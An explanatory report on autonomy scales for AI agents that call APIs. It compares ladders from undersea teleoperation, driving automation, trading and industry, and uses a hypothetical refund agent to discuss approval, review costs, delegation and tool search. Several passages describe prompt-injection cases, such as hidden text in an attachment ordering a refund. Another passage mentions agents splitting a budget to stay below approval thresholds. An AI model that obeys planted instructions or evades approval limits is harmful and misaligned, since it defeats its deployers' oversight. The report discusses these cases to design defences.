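# Autonomy levels for AI systems that act through APIs

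## APIs, agents and what autonomy measures

An autonomy level is a rating of how far a system acts without human involvement. Engineers wrote early autonomy scales for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry has the best-known scale. Researchers and companies have since proposed many more for AI systems that operate other software. None of these scales is the accepted standard, and they do not all measure the same thing.

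The AI systems in this report operate other software through application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets one program request data or an action from another. A weather app, for example, gets the forecasts it displays by sending a request, known as a call, to a weather service's API. In ordinary software, a programmer decides beforehand which calls the program will make and when. An AI agent, which is software built around an AI model, pursues a goal by choosing and making the calls itself, reading the results and continuing.

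*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of an AI agent and noted that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic describes language models that direct their own processes and tool use. The number of tools an agent can call keeps growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to AI models. The study counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share of tools that take actions.

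### A refund agent, and one of its calls

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The developer connected the agent to the shop's own systems so that it can read orders, send refunds and write emails. The customer-service staff are its users because they gave it the standing task of handling refund requests, while the customers' messages are inputs to that task. About 1,000 requests arrive each day, so the agent would make about 3,000 calls a day if it looked up the order, sent a refund and wrote an email for each one. Some parcels also travel with a small courier whose tracking API nobody connected in advance. To check whether a coat returned through this courier has reached the warehouse, the agent would have to find the API during the task (run-time discovery) and obtain a credential, which is a key or token that proves it is allowed to make calls.

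Suppose a customer writes that a €60 coat arrived torn. The software around the model, usually called the host, passes the message to the model along with a list of tools. A tool is an API or function described to the model so that the model can request its use. The description gives the tool's name, a line or two on what it does, and the details it needs, such as an order number. The model's output is text, so it responds with a request in a fixed format that contains the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.

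The host checks that the request is well formed, attaches the shop's credential and sends the call to the order system. The order system first checks who is calling (authentication), then whether that caller may do this particular thing (authorisation). A caller can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a token may be valid, but its scope, the set of calls it allows, may cover only reading orders. If both checks succeed, the order system returns the record, the host adds it to the model's input, and the model writes its next request, perhaps for a €60 refund. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing reply instead of a request.

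A shop can put a rule or a person between the model's request and the host's call. Surapani and colleagues base their whole analysis on this point. They argue that the system should decide permission for each call, because a broad credential granted at the start doesn't establish whether a given refund fits the task. They also point out that the party choosing the action, the person who wanted the task done, the software holding the credential and the service receiving the call may all be different. A shop can change an agent's autonomy without changing its model or tools, because changing a few lines in the host can turn a closely watched agent into an unattended one.

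### Reading, writing and undoing

A read call only fetches data, while a write call changes something. Sending an email counts as a write, as does sending money. Surapani and colleagues distinguish low-risk reads from high-consequence writes but hold that both need authorisation. Reads can also lead to harm. When the refund agent fetches an order record, the customer's home address becomes part of the model's text, and a later email can include that address and go to the wrong customer. Incoming text can also contain instructions that the model may follow, such as a line at the end of a complaint about a torn coat telling the agent to pay out the maximum.

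Calls also differ in whether anyone can undo their effects. Adding a note to an order is a write, but the shop can delete the note later. Nobody can recall an email that the customer has read. A refund lies in between, since the shop can ask for its money back and may get it. This is a reason to distinguish approval, a person's consent before a call takes effect, from review afterwards. Review can correct the note and prevent the next bad email, but it can't undo one the customer has already read.

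### Automation, autonomy, capability and agency

Writers on agents often use these four words interchangeably. Automation is the broadest term and means that a machine or program does work a person would otherwise do. For example, a fixed script can refund an order whenever the courier marks the parcel as lost and the order cost less than €20. The script runs unattended, but the programmer made every decision in it. If autonomy were measured only by the absence of people, this script would score as high as any agent could. Scales of agent autonomy therefore apply only to systems in which a model chooses the next step, and they grade how much people are involved.

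*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and bases its five-level scale on the user's role. The user may itself be an AI system. An agent whose only user is another AI system can therefore have low autonomy under this definition, because its user is closely involved, yet be highly autonomous in the plainer sense of acting without human involvement.

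Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone allows it. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the range of actions the agent's tools allow. To show how agency differs from autonomy, they describe an agent that has only a calculator API. Its agency is low because it cannot browse the web or touch a file, but its autonomy is high if it runs continuously in the background of an application and does large volumes of calculations unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

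The same distinctions apply to the refund agent. A better model raises its capability, connecting the courier's API widens its agency, and removing the employee who clicks "approve" raises its autonomy. The shop can remove that approval step without changing the model or the tools. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which seems right but incomplete. They concede that capability may influence autonomy. This is plausible because an agent that keeps getting stuck will keep going back to its users, however it was designed.

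### Ten levels under the sea

Later scales owe a good deal to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, from a distance. Their ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a decision. The wording now in general use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and some later writers credit the levels to that paper altogether. In paraphrase:

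1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person if it decides to.
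10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when no employee responds. At level 5, the agent proposes a €60 refund, which goes out only if an employee approves it. At level 6, the refund goes out after, say, ten minutes unless an employee objects, so all of the agent's refunds would go out even if the whole team were at lunch.

A single ladder can't properly describe a system that is at the top for one part of a job and near the bottom for another. For this reason, Parasuraman and colleagues' 2000 paper separated four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A cautious version of the refund agent might fetch the order and work out by itself whether the customer is within the return period, then propose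 a refund for an employee to accept or change, and leave the payment to that employee. It would get four ratings, one for each function, and "level 4" would describe only the third, selecting a decision. The researchers also warned that automation changes the work left to people and puts new demands on them, rather than simply taking work away. Most later scales returned to a single ladder, probably because one number is easier to remember.

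### The six driving levels

The ladder that most people know is the one for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), usually cited by its document number, J3016, sorts driving features into six levels. SAE International is an engineering standards body. SAE International (2021) kept the six levels and their names, and in September 2026 SAE International (2026) reworded the short descriptions to make the differences easier to grasp. Four questions separate the levels: who performs the steering and speed control, who monitors the road and responds to it, who takes over when something fails, and under which conditions the feature works. (The 2018 text counts five, because it treats steering *or* speed and steering *and* speed as separate steps.)

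| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and response | Takeover | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | User, when alerted | Limited |
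| 4 High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly. At level 3 the user may stop watching but must respond when the car issues a request to intervene or when something has evidently broken. A level 4 car doesn't rely on the user to respond. If it fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, it brings itself to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights. The road types, weather, lighting and geography a car was built for make up its operational design domain. Only level 5 covers all the conditions a human driver could manage.

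People who borrow SAE International's table of driving automation levels tend to omit its rules. A level applies to the feature in use, so one car may offer level 1 cruise control, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what the feature is designed to do, and SAE held in 2018 that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 when a test driver is at the wheel. The numbers are labels, so level 4 is not "better" than level 3, and fractional levels such as 2.5 are not allowed.

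J3016 combines the division of roles between person and machine with the difficulty of the conditions in a single set of levels for simplicity, as its 2018 text states. This matters for anyone designing a scale for agents, because a higher level doesn't always mean a harder task. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Like the calculator agent, the shuttle has a high level of autonomy at an easy task.

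SAE International's J3016 avoids the word "autonomous", partly because a vehicle that depends on outside entities for important functions ought to be called cooperative rather than autonomous. By that test, hardly any API-calling agent would be autonomous, since each call to an outside service depends on somebody else's software. Writers on AI have kept the word, but they use it to mean operating without people rather than without outside systems.

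J3016 has critics even in driving automation, the field it was written for. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use it and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what its audience understands. They added that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to devise.

### In, on and out of the loop

People use looser terms alongside the numbered levels. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot act without that person's consent or participation, as when an employee must approve each refund. A person is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or redirect it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody approves calls or steers the run. Operation is supervised when someone is in or on the loop and fully autonomous otherwise, though scales differ on how much control people may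 keep over a fully autonomous system, such as a switch that turns the whole system off.

These phrases fit the ladders only roughly. Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level ladder have a person in the loop, and the veto at level 6 puts the person on the loop. Level 7 is harder to classify because an employee who hears about a refund after it has gone out can't stop it but can still step in before the next one. Level 3 of the driving ladder is also hard to classify, because the user doesn't have to watch the driving but must be ready to respond to an alert.

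Being on the loop is harder than it sounds. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automated workplaces in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, because the level depends on the expected role rather than actual behaviour. By the same rule, an employee at the shop who clicks "approve" without reading still counts as an approver. One employee covering all 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day would have under 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. People disagree about whether a scale should rate the expected role or the person's actual attention, and the driving levels rate the expected role.

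### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The operational design domain is the driving concept that agent designers would most like to have, but it is hard to apply to agents. Sean Falconer, who works for the software vendor Confluent, argued in VentureBeat that the "road" for an agent is the entire internet, where site owners redesign pages overnight and companies withdraw APIs. He recommends giving agents a closed set of tools and data sources instead. The refund agent comes fairly close to that while it stays within the shop's own systems, but not when it goes looking for the courier. Even a closed set of tools is less stable than a motorway. If the payment provider switches its refund API from cents to euros, a request for 6000 becomes a €6,000 refund instead of a €60 one, even though the agent has not changed.

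The agent could also repeat that mistake more often than a driver could. A driver supervises one car on one road, while an agent receiving 1,000 requests a day handles about 40 an hour. If the host runs many copies in parallel, a whole day's refunds could go out within minutes, and a busier system could make thousands of calls at once. SAE International allows for a dispatcher who sends out many driverless vehicles at levels 4 and 5, but each vehicle still meets its hazards one at a time. Nobody can be on the loop for a thousand simultaneous calls the way a driver is for one car. At best, a person can watch totals or set a limit that halts the agent once the day's refunds pass some amount.

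The J3016 driving levels also exclude decisions about whether, when and where to travel, because they cover only the moment-to-moment work of driving. An agent often makes similar decisions. When told to deal with a complaint, for example, it may choose to issue a refund, send a replacement or ask the courier a question. A scale copied closely from J3016 would have no way to record who made that choice.

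A car can limit the danger by halting on the shoulder, but an agent that halts after sending the refund and before sending the email leaves the job half done, and halting does not bring the money back. However, an agent can nearly always pause to ask permission before it acts, which a car at speed cannot do before each turn of the wheel. The request for the €60 refund can sit in a queue overnight until an employee looks at it, which only makes the customer wait until morning. Driving levels have no step at which a person approves each manoeuvre because there is no time for one on the road, whereas a scale for agents can be built around approval.

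## Levels by what a system may do without approval

An agent can pause for approval before any call, so one way to grade it is by the calls it may make without pausing. At the lowest level, the system may only read. At successively higher levels, it may propose a write call, send one after a person approves it, and send one without approval. Some scales add a final level, where the system may pass permission on to other agents.

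### Five levels from a trading profile

A compact example comes from share trading. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes the Trading Governance Profile (TGP v0.1), a prototype vocabulary for spelling out what an AI agent may do with a brokerage account. It has five autonomy levels, which refer to "consequential" actions, meaning those that change something outside the agent, such as placing an order. In paraphrase:

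- **A0:** The agent only observes. It neither analyses nor acts.
- **A1:** It analyses, explains, recommends and drafts proposals, but cannot itself cause a consequential effect.
- **A2:** It takes a consequential action only after a person approves it or an equivalent outside confirmation arrives.
- **A3:** It takes consequential actions alone, within set limits.
- **A4:** It acts alone and also delegates limited authority to subordinate agents.

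Shajari, an independent researcher, presents the levels as specific to this profile, but they also fit the refund agent fairly well, because a share order and a refund are both write calls that move money. The A3 limits in this table are invented.

| Level | Calls the agent makes | Credential scope | What an employee does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 Observe | Looks up the order | Read orders | Judges the complaint, sends the refund, writes the email | The wrong order on the screen, or an address shown to someone who shouldn't see it |
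| A1 Propose | Looks up the order; its drafts are only text | Read orders | Checks the drafts, then sends the refund and the email | Wasted time, or €60 if the employee trusts a bad draft |
| A2 Act after approval | Looks up the order; sends the refund and the email once approved | Read orders, send refunds, send email | Approves or rejects each refund and email | €60 if the employee approves a wrong refund |
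| A3 Act within limits | The same calls, without waiting | The same, up to €100 per refund and €50,000 a day | Handles larger refunds, checks totals and logs | €60 for every repeat, until someone notices or the daily limit stops it |
| A4 Delegate | The same, and hands tasks to other agents | The same, plus the right to issue narrower credentials | Sets limits for the whole group of agents | As at A3, plus errors that pass from agent to agent |

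Each level differs from the one below it in one respect. An agent at A1 may make recommendations, which an agent at A0 may not. At A2, the agent's own software can send write calls, but only after confirmation. At A3, it can send them without confirmation, and at A4 the agent may also give another agent permission to act.

The move from A1 to A2 usually gets too little attention. At A1, the shop doesn't have to give the agent's host a refund credential, so if a complaint contains a planted instruction to pay out the maximum, the worst result is a bad draft on an employee's screen. At A2, the host has the credential and only the approval step stands between the model's request and the payment, so a bug that skips this step pays out real money. The payment provider can't block the unapproved refund because it receives the same call from A2 and A3 agents and can't tell whether anyone approved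 it.

A2 also has a loophole, because Shajari's definition accepts an "equivalent external confirmation" in place of a person's approval. If the shop let a second program confirm each refund, the agent would still be at A2 even though no person had approved the refund.

### Other ladders of permission

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a textbook preprint by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), divides a system's authority into data access, inference rights (what it may work out about a person), tool rights (which tools it may call, and with what values) and action rights (which effects it may cause, and up to what amount). Its spectrum has six levels: prompt and response, retrieval, tool use, single agent, multi-agent system and swarm. A system's level depends on which rights it uses with no human present when it acts. Every level includes data access and inference.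 Tool rights begin at level three, action rights at level four and delegation at level five. The book names no further right for level six, where control applies to a whole fleet of agents.

An agent that chooses its own order lookups is therefore at level three, and one that also sends refunds without approval is at level four. An agent that must wait for approval before each refund stays at level three, because a human is present whenever money moves. The spectrum puts A1 and A2 on the same level, even though the host has a refund credential only in A2.

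*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), uses four levels for AI systems that help engineers keep networks and cloud services running. A read-only copilot retrieves and summarises information. A tool-grounded analyst investigates faults using logs and measurements. A write-limited planner prepares changes and may carry out some of them within bounds. A closed-loop controller keeps making changes and checking their results. The survey formally defines each level as a set of read tools, a set of write tools and a set of gates, which are checks that the agent cannot bypass. A gate may be a person's approval, an automatic policy check or a trial of the change on a small part of the network.

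Bilal and colleagues add what they call an assurance contract. For each level, it links the tools the agent may use to the evidence it must collect, the checks its proposals must pass, a budget for the run, and duties to undo changes and keep records. A contract for the refund agent might require the order record and a photo of the torn coat before any refund, allow at most ten calls per complaint, and name the employee who tries to recover a wrong payment. None of the other scales in this group builds these duties so firmly into the definition of a level.

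Bilal and colleagues also classified 13 published systems on the ladder as one read-only copilot, seven tool-grounded analysts and five write-limited planners. None showed broad closed-loop control with independent assurance, the top rung. Four of the five planners carried out changes within bounds, mostly in test settings, but no study followed a change from proposal through independent checking and execution to a complete undo. The researchers searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and warn that companies describe some systems only in product documents, or not at all. Their count therefore shows how little published evidence exists for the top rung, but companies may be running such controllers without publishing tests of them.

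Industry advice tends to be simpler. Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, published four levels in May 2026, as IT-Online reported: observe, advise, act with approval and act autonomously. Agents at the first two levels have read-only access, so their call logs might look identical, but people use their output differently. Gartner warns that a recommendation can anchor the reader's judgement, and it recommends testing advising agents for accuracy and training users in how far to rely on them. At the third level, a person must approve every action, and Gartner cautions that approval is a weaker safeguard when people are rushed or tired. At the fourth level, people review exceptions, logs and overall results, while automatic "circuit breakers" halt the agent when it crosses a threshold.

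The four scales line up roughly as follows.

| What the system may do | TGP v0.1 | Rights-based spectrum | Network operations | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | A0 | 1 Prompt and response, 2 Retrieval | Read-only copilot | 1 Observe |
| Read and recommend | A1 | 3 Tool use | Tool-grounded analyst | 2 Advise |
| Send write calls after approval | A2 | 3 Tool use | Write-limited planner | 3 Act with approval |
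| Send write calls alone, within limits | A3 | 4 Single agent | Closed-loop controller | 4 Act autonomously |
| Pass permission to other agents | A4 | 5 Multi-agent system, 6 Swarm | No rung | No level |

The network column matches least closely, because a planner that carries out small changes by itself already does some of what A3 describes. None of the four scales is an accepted standard. "Level 3" means that every action needs approval on Gartner's scale, but not on the rights-based one.

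### Limits within a level, and demotion

TGP keeps the autonomy level separate from the list of permitted actions and from the limits on them. A sample profile in Shajari shows why. The agent may trade three named shares, may never withdraw cash, and has a maximum level of A3. Orders above $20,000 need a person's approval, and no order may exceed $30,000. A3 therefore describes how the agent handles a $15,000 order, which it can place alone, but not a $25,000 order, which must wait for approval, or a $35,000 order, which it cannot place.

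A3 is also only the agent's maximum level. The profile lists nine conditions for autonomous trading, among them evidence that the model works, reliable market data and a healthy connection to the broker. If support for any of them lapses, the agent drops to A1 and may only propose orders, of at most $1,000. Shajari distinguishes valid evidence from evidence that still applies. A test of last month's model remains valid, but it may reveal little about its replacement. By this reasoning, a shop that swapped the model behind its refund agent would return the agent to A1 until the shop had tested the new model.

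An agent may still have calls waiting to run when it is demoted. Suppose the refund agent, working at A3, queues a refund at 5 p.m. and the shop demotes the agent at 6 p.m. Software that treats the queued refund as settled will still pay it. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority. A refund authorised under version 41 then fails the check at the payment gateway once version 42 is in force, and needs a new authorisation.

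Shajari tested this design with 48 trading scenarios and 25 tests of the general mechanism, using a simulated broker. The software demoted the agent, restored its authority and rejected outdated orders as intended. Shajari wrote both the software and the scenarios, so the tests show that the mechanism runs as designed, but not that five levels are the right number or that demotion prevents losses. Shajari also notes that an attacker could feed the system alarming evidence just to keep an agent's authority low. For example, many suspicious complaints might demote the refund agent to A1, leaving its staff to send 1,000 refunds a day by hand.

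According to IT-Online, Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. A demotion rule written in advance is meant to avoid this situation.

### Passing permission to another agent

Two of the four scales have a separate level for delegation because an instruction can gain authority as agents pass it on. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with three agents that handle citizens' complaints for a state revenue department in India. A citizen attaches a scanned document containing text, invisible to people but readable by the model, that orders a refund of 5,000 rupees. The first agent repeats the instruction in its summary, the second requests the refund, and the third has a tool for sending refunds. All three agents work as designed, but the department is about to pay a refund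 based only on text in an attachment.

Their remedy is a rule that an agent can pass on only the rights it holds itself. The second agent has no right to make payments, so the software strips the payment from its request and records the removal. This works whether or not anyone recognises the attack. But the rule would also strip out a genuine refund requested along the same route, and someone who holds the right to pay would have to grant it.

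The book calculates how much the rule reduces unauthorised actions. If each handover has an 8% chance of including a request that exceeds the sender's authority, and nothing checks for this, 22.1% of tasks end in an unauthorised action after three handovers and 48.7% after eight. If a check at each handover catches 95% of these requests, the figure for eight handovers drops to 3.16%. A further check on the final action, catching 90% of what remains, lowers it to 0.32%. Darapaneni and colleagues chose the percentages for illustration. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they concede may be wrong. For example, an attacker who controls the first message influences every later step. The calculation is therefore more useful as an argument for short chains than as a prediction of how often a real chain would fail.

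### When review is worth its cost

None of these scales determines which level a shop should pick. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a formula for this, their equation 4.2. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, so that 0 means people review everything and 1 means they review nothing. Let *c* be the cost of one review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, averaged over good and bad actions alike. The expected cost per action is then:

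T(a) = c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviewing, and the second is the harm from everything else. The factor β represents how errors spread. In the book's example, a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The book argues that a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

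If β is zero, the answer is all or nothing. People should review every action when *h* is greater than *c*, and none when it is smaller. If β is above zero, a middle course can be cheapest. Leaving slightly more unreviewed saves *c* for each extra action but adds harm of h(1 + 2βa), and the best point is where the two are equal:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

With β at 1.5, an agent whose harm per action is 0.3 times the cost of a review should do 78% of its work unreviewed. (The book calls this ratio "a third", but an exact third gives 67%.) The share falls to 8% at a ratio of 0.8, and to zero once harm exceeds the cost of review. If harm is below a quarter of the review cost, a* exceeds 1 and reviewing nothing minimizes total cost, so the formula doesn't fully support Darapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when errors spread.

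The formula has practical weaknesses. It assumes that review catches every error, and it doesn't show which actions to review. The paper describes it as a conceptual model and notes that nobody has estimated its parameters. The paper also treats *a* as the level on its six-level spectrum, although *a* is a share of actions and a level is a set of rights. If employees check one refund in five, *a* is 0.8 whether they pick the largest refunds or draw them at random.

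A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how much that choice matters for the refund agent. The agent sends 1,000 refunds a day, 1% of them are wrong, and a wrong refund costs the shop €40 on average. A review costs €0.50 and catches 80% of errors, and errors don't spread.

Without any review, ten wrong refunds cost the shop €400 a day. Reviewing all 1,000 refunds costs €500 a day and saves €320, which leaves the shop €180 a day worse off than no review. Having an employee review only the 50 largest costs €25 a day. On average, one of these is wrong every two days and loses €300. That is an average loss of €150 a day, and review saves 80% of it, or €120.

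| Policy | Cost of review | Remaining loss | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | €0 | €400 | €400 |
| Review everything | €500 | €80 | €580 |
| Review the 50 largest | €25 | €280 | €305 |

On these figures, a review saves more than it costs when a wrong refund would lose more than €62.50, because 1% of that amount times 80% is €0.50, the cost of a review. Reviewing the refund for the €60 coat would cost slightly more than it saves. Checking the 50 largest refunds would be worthwhile even if tired reviewers caught only 40% of errors, because it would save €60 and cost €25.

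It does depend on errors not spreading. The shop's expected harm per refund is €0.40 and a review costs €0.50, a ratio of 0.8. Under the book's formula, the shop should review nothing if β is zero and about 92% of refunds if β is 1.5. Since nobody has measured β, a real shop can't use the formula to decide how many refunds to review. But some spreading errors are easier to stop without review. For example, the payment provider's switch from cents to euros would push every €60 refund over the agent's €100 limit, and if the provider enforces that limit, the first wrong refund would fail.

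### A level for each kind of call

The cheapest policy in this example sets the agent's level by refund size, with A3 for small refunds and A2 for large ones, just as Shajari's sample agent changes level at $20,000. Darapaneni and colleagues reach the same view from their formula and recommend "a schedule of autonomy by action class, not a single number". They add that the law may require a person for some decisions whatever the cost, and that the number of reviewers limits how many actions a company can review. At €20 an hour, €0.50 buys 90 seconds of a reviewer's time, so reviewing all 1,000 refunds would take 25 hours of work a day.

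Calls can be divided by amount, but the book also proposes dividing them by whether anyone can undo them. An agent may take reversible actions alone, while a person reviews irreversible ones first. The book counts payments as irreversible because a customer has still received a refund even if the shop later takes it back. By that rule every refund would need approval, even one of €5, although reviewing it costs €0.50 and saves four cents on the figures above. Cost and reversibility lead to the same decision for large payments but conflict for small ones, where cost seems the better guide, provided that a daily limit caps the total.

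A sensible schedule for the refund agent might let it look up orders, add notes and send refunds of up to €60 without approval, but require it to ask an employee about larger refunds. The agent would also need approval to request a credential for the small courier's tracking API, since the credential would widen what it can do later. "A3 for refunds up to €60" would describe this arrangement more accurately than "the agent is at A3."

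Levels set for each kind of call can miss harmless calls that add up to a harmful result. Darapaneni and colleagues mention a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email, which together can leak a document, and a pair of purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches the amount that triggers approval. The refund agent could settle a €300 complaint with five refunds of €60, each within its limit, so the shop would also need to limit the total per customer. TGP supports limits of this sort with fields for the number of orders in a period and the largest loss allowed in a day.

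## Levels by who finds and chooses the API

Approval levels grade whether a proposed call has to wait for a person, but not where the call came from. An agent that makes calls without approval and within set limits is at A3 on the trading scale, whether a programmer wrote the call into the software years ago or the model found the API ten minutes ago on a website that nobody at the shop has visited.

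### From a fixed call to self-written code

The model's share of the decisions behind a call can grow in six steps:

1. The program makes a fixed call. It looks up the order whenever a complaint arrives. A model may write the email that follows, but it has no influence on which calls the program makes.
2. The model picks a branch. It labels the complaint "damaged" or "late", and the program runs the calls that a programmer wrote for that case.
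3. The model picks a tool from a supplied list and fills in the arguments, such as an order number and €60.
4. The model decides how many calls to make. After each result it requests another call or stops, so one complaint may take two calls and the next one nine.
5. The model searches for an API that is not on its list, either in a public registry or on an unfamiliar website.
6. The model writes its own code to call the API, and the host runs it.

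The last two steps can come in either order. An agent can call a newly found API without writing code if its host includes a general tool for sending web requests. An agent can also write code that calls only the tools its developer supplied.

Each call may also need a credential, an account with the service and a way to pay. Surapani and colleagues assign the credentials to the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and selects its tools. This works as long as people know in advance which APIs the agent will use.

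| What the model decides | Credential | Account | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the calls | The shop supplies one for the fixed call | The shop opened it earlier | The shop pays a predictable amount |
| Which branch runs | The shop's credential must cover every branch | The shop opened it earlier | The dearest branch sets the maximum |
| Which tool to use, with which arguments | The shop's credentials must cover every tool on the list | The shop opened one for each service | The shop pays, and the cost depends on the model's choice |
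| How many calls to make | As above | As above | The shop pays, and the bill has no ceiling unless the host caps the calls |
| Which unfamiliar API to use | Nobody has one yet, unless the API is open to all | A person signs up, unless the provider lets software do so | A person enters card details, unless the API is free or the agent can spend money |
| What code to run | Any key the code can reach, including one a developer left lying around | As for the API it calls | As for the API it calls |

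When an agent finds an API by itself, signing up and paying may be the only steps that still need a person. This safeguard exists because the provider wants a name and a card number, not because the shop designed it. It disappears if the provider starts giving keys to any program that fills in a form.

### Listing and searching tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent's host learns which tools exist. Someone first connects the host to a server, a program that offers tools. The host requests a listing, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. When the model picks a tool, the host sends the call to the server. The specification calls this design "model-controlled" (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). Using MCP doesn't determine a system's level, however. AI Engineer's guide to MCP notes that ordinary code can list and call the same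 tools without a model.

A server's list of tools can change while the agent is in service. The server may add tools and notify the host, or return only the tools that the caller's credential covers. Suppose the shop's payment provider adds a gift-card tool overnight. The refund agent could have it by morning, before anyone at the shop has read its description. This is a borderline case of run-time discovery, because a developer connected the server but never saw the tool. The specification requires hosts to treat a server's notes about how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a tool described as read-only might also write data.

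The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. The July 2026 release of Model Context Protocol (2026) added a new way for the server to ask for confirmation. The server answers a call with a request for more input, and the host sends the call again with the user's reply attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this to have users confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data. A payment provider could use it to confirm a large refund, but the reply comes through the shop's host, so the provider still has to trust that a person wrote it.

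Long lists of tools also cause problems. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five connected services with 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) before any work begins. According to the company's developer documentation, *Tool search tool*, its model Claude also gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50.

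Anthropic's remedy is tool search. The developer still sends every tool description with each request, but marks most of them, up to 10,000, as deferred. The model starts with a search tool and a few common tools. It searches for others by keyword or text pattern, gets up to five matches by default, and chooses among them. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, with some exceptions.

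Tool search covers only the list that the developer supplied, although Anthropic says that Claude "discovers" tools this way. If a search result refers to a tool outside that list, the request fails. An agent with tool search therefore still picks from a supplied list, though few people will have read all 10,000 entries.

### How often the right tool turns up

In Anthropic's tests on large tool collections, tool search raised Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The company didn't publish the tasks or the number of tools, and it has since deprecated Opus 4.5 on its own platforms, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

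MCPProxy's *Pure BM25 Hits 14% Accuracy at Scale* (2026) reports the software company StackOne's test of the search step alone, with no model making the final choice. StackOne wrote ten plain-language requests for each of 270 business tools, and expanded the collection to 916 tools for its larger tests. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, put the right tool first for 14% of requests but among the first five for 87%.

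Another company, Arcade, connected 4,027 tools for services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce to Anthropic's tool search and ran 25 routine tasks. In *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened*, Gustin reports success rates of 56% for pattern search and 64% for keyword search.

| Test | Tasks | Tools | Model or search method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal evaluations | Not published | Opus 4 | 49% without tool search, 74% with it |
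| | | | Opus 4.5 | 79.5% without, 88.1% with |
| StackOne, from MCPProxy | 2,700 requests | 270, expanded to 916 | BM25 | 14% first, 87% in top five |
| | | | Weighted keywords (TF-IDF) | 21% first, 90% in top five |
| | | | Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 38% first, 85% in top five |
| | | | Second pass that re-sorts the results | Over 40% first, over 90% in top five |
| Gustin | 25 routine tasks | 4,027 | Claude with pattern search | 56% |
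| | | | Claude with keyword search | 64% |

The top-five figures matter more for an agent than the 14%, because the model reads the descriptions of all five tools before choosing. Under BM25, the right tool was missing from the five for about 350 of StackOne's 2,700 requests, and in those cases the model can't choose it without searching again.

Gustin's results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that accuracy stays high across thousands of tools. But the two scores are 14 and 16 successes out of 25 tasks, a sample so small that the true rate for keyword search could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 80%. Arcade and MCPProxy also sell software for connecting agents to tools, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the built-in or simplest search falls short. An independent test with published tasks and current models would be better evidence than all three.

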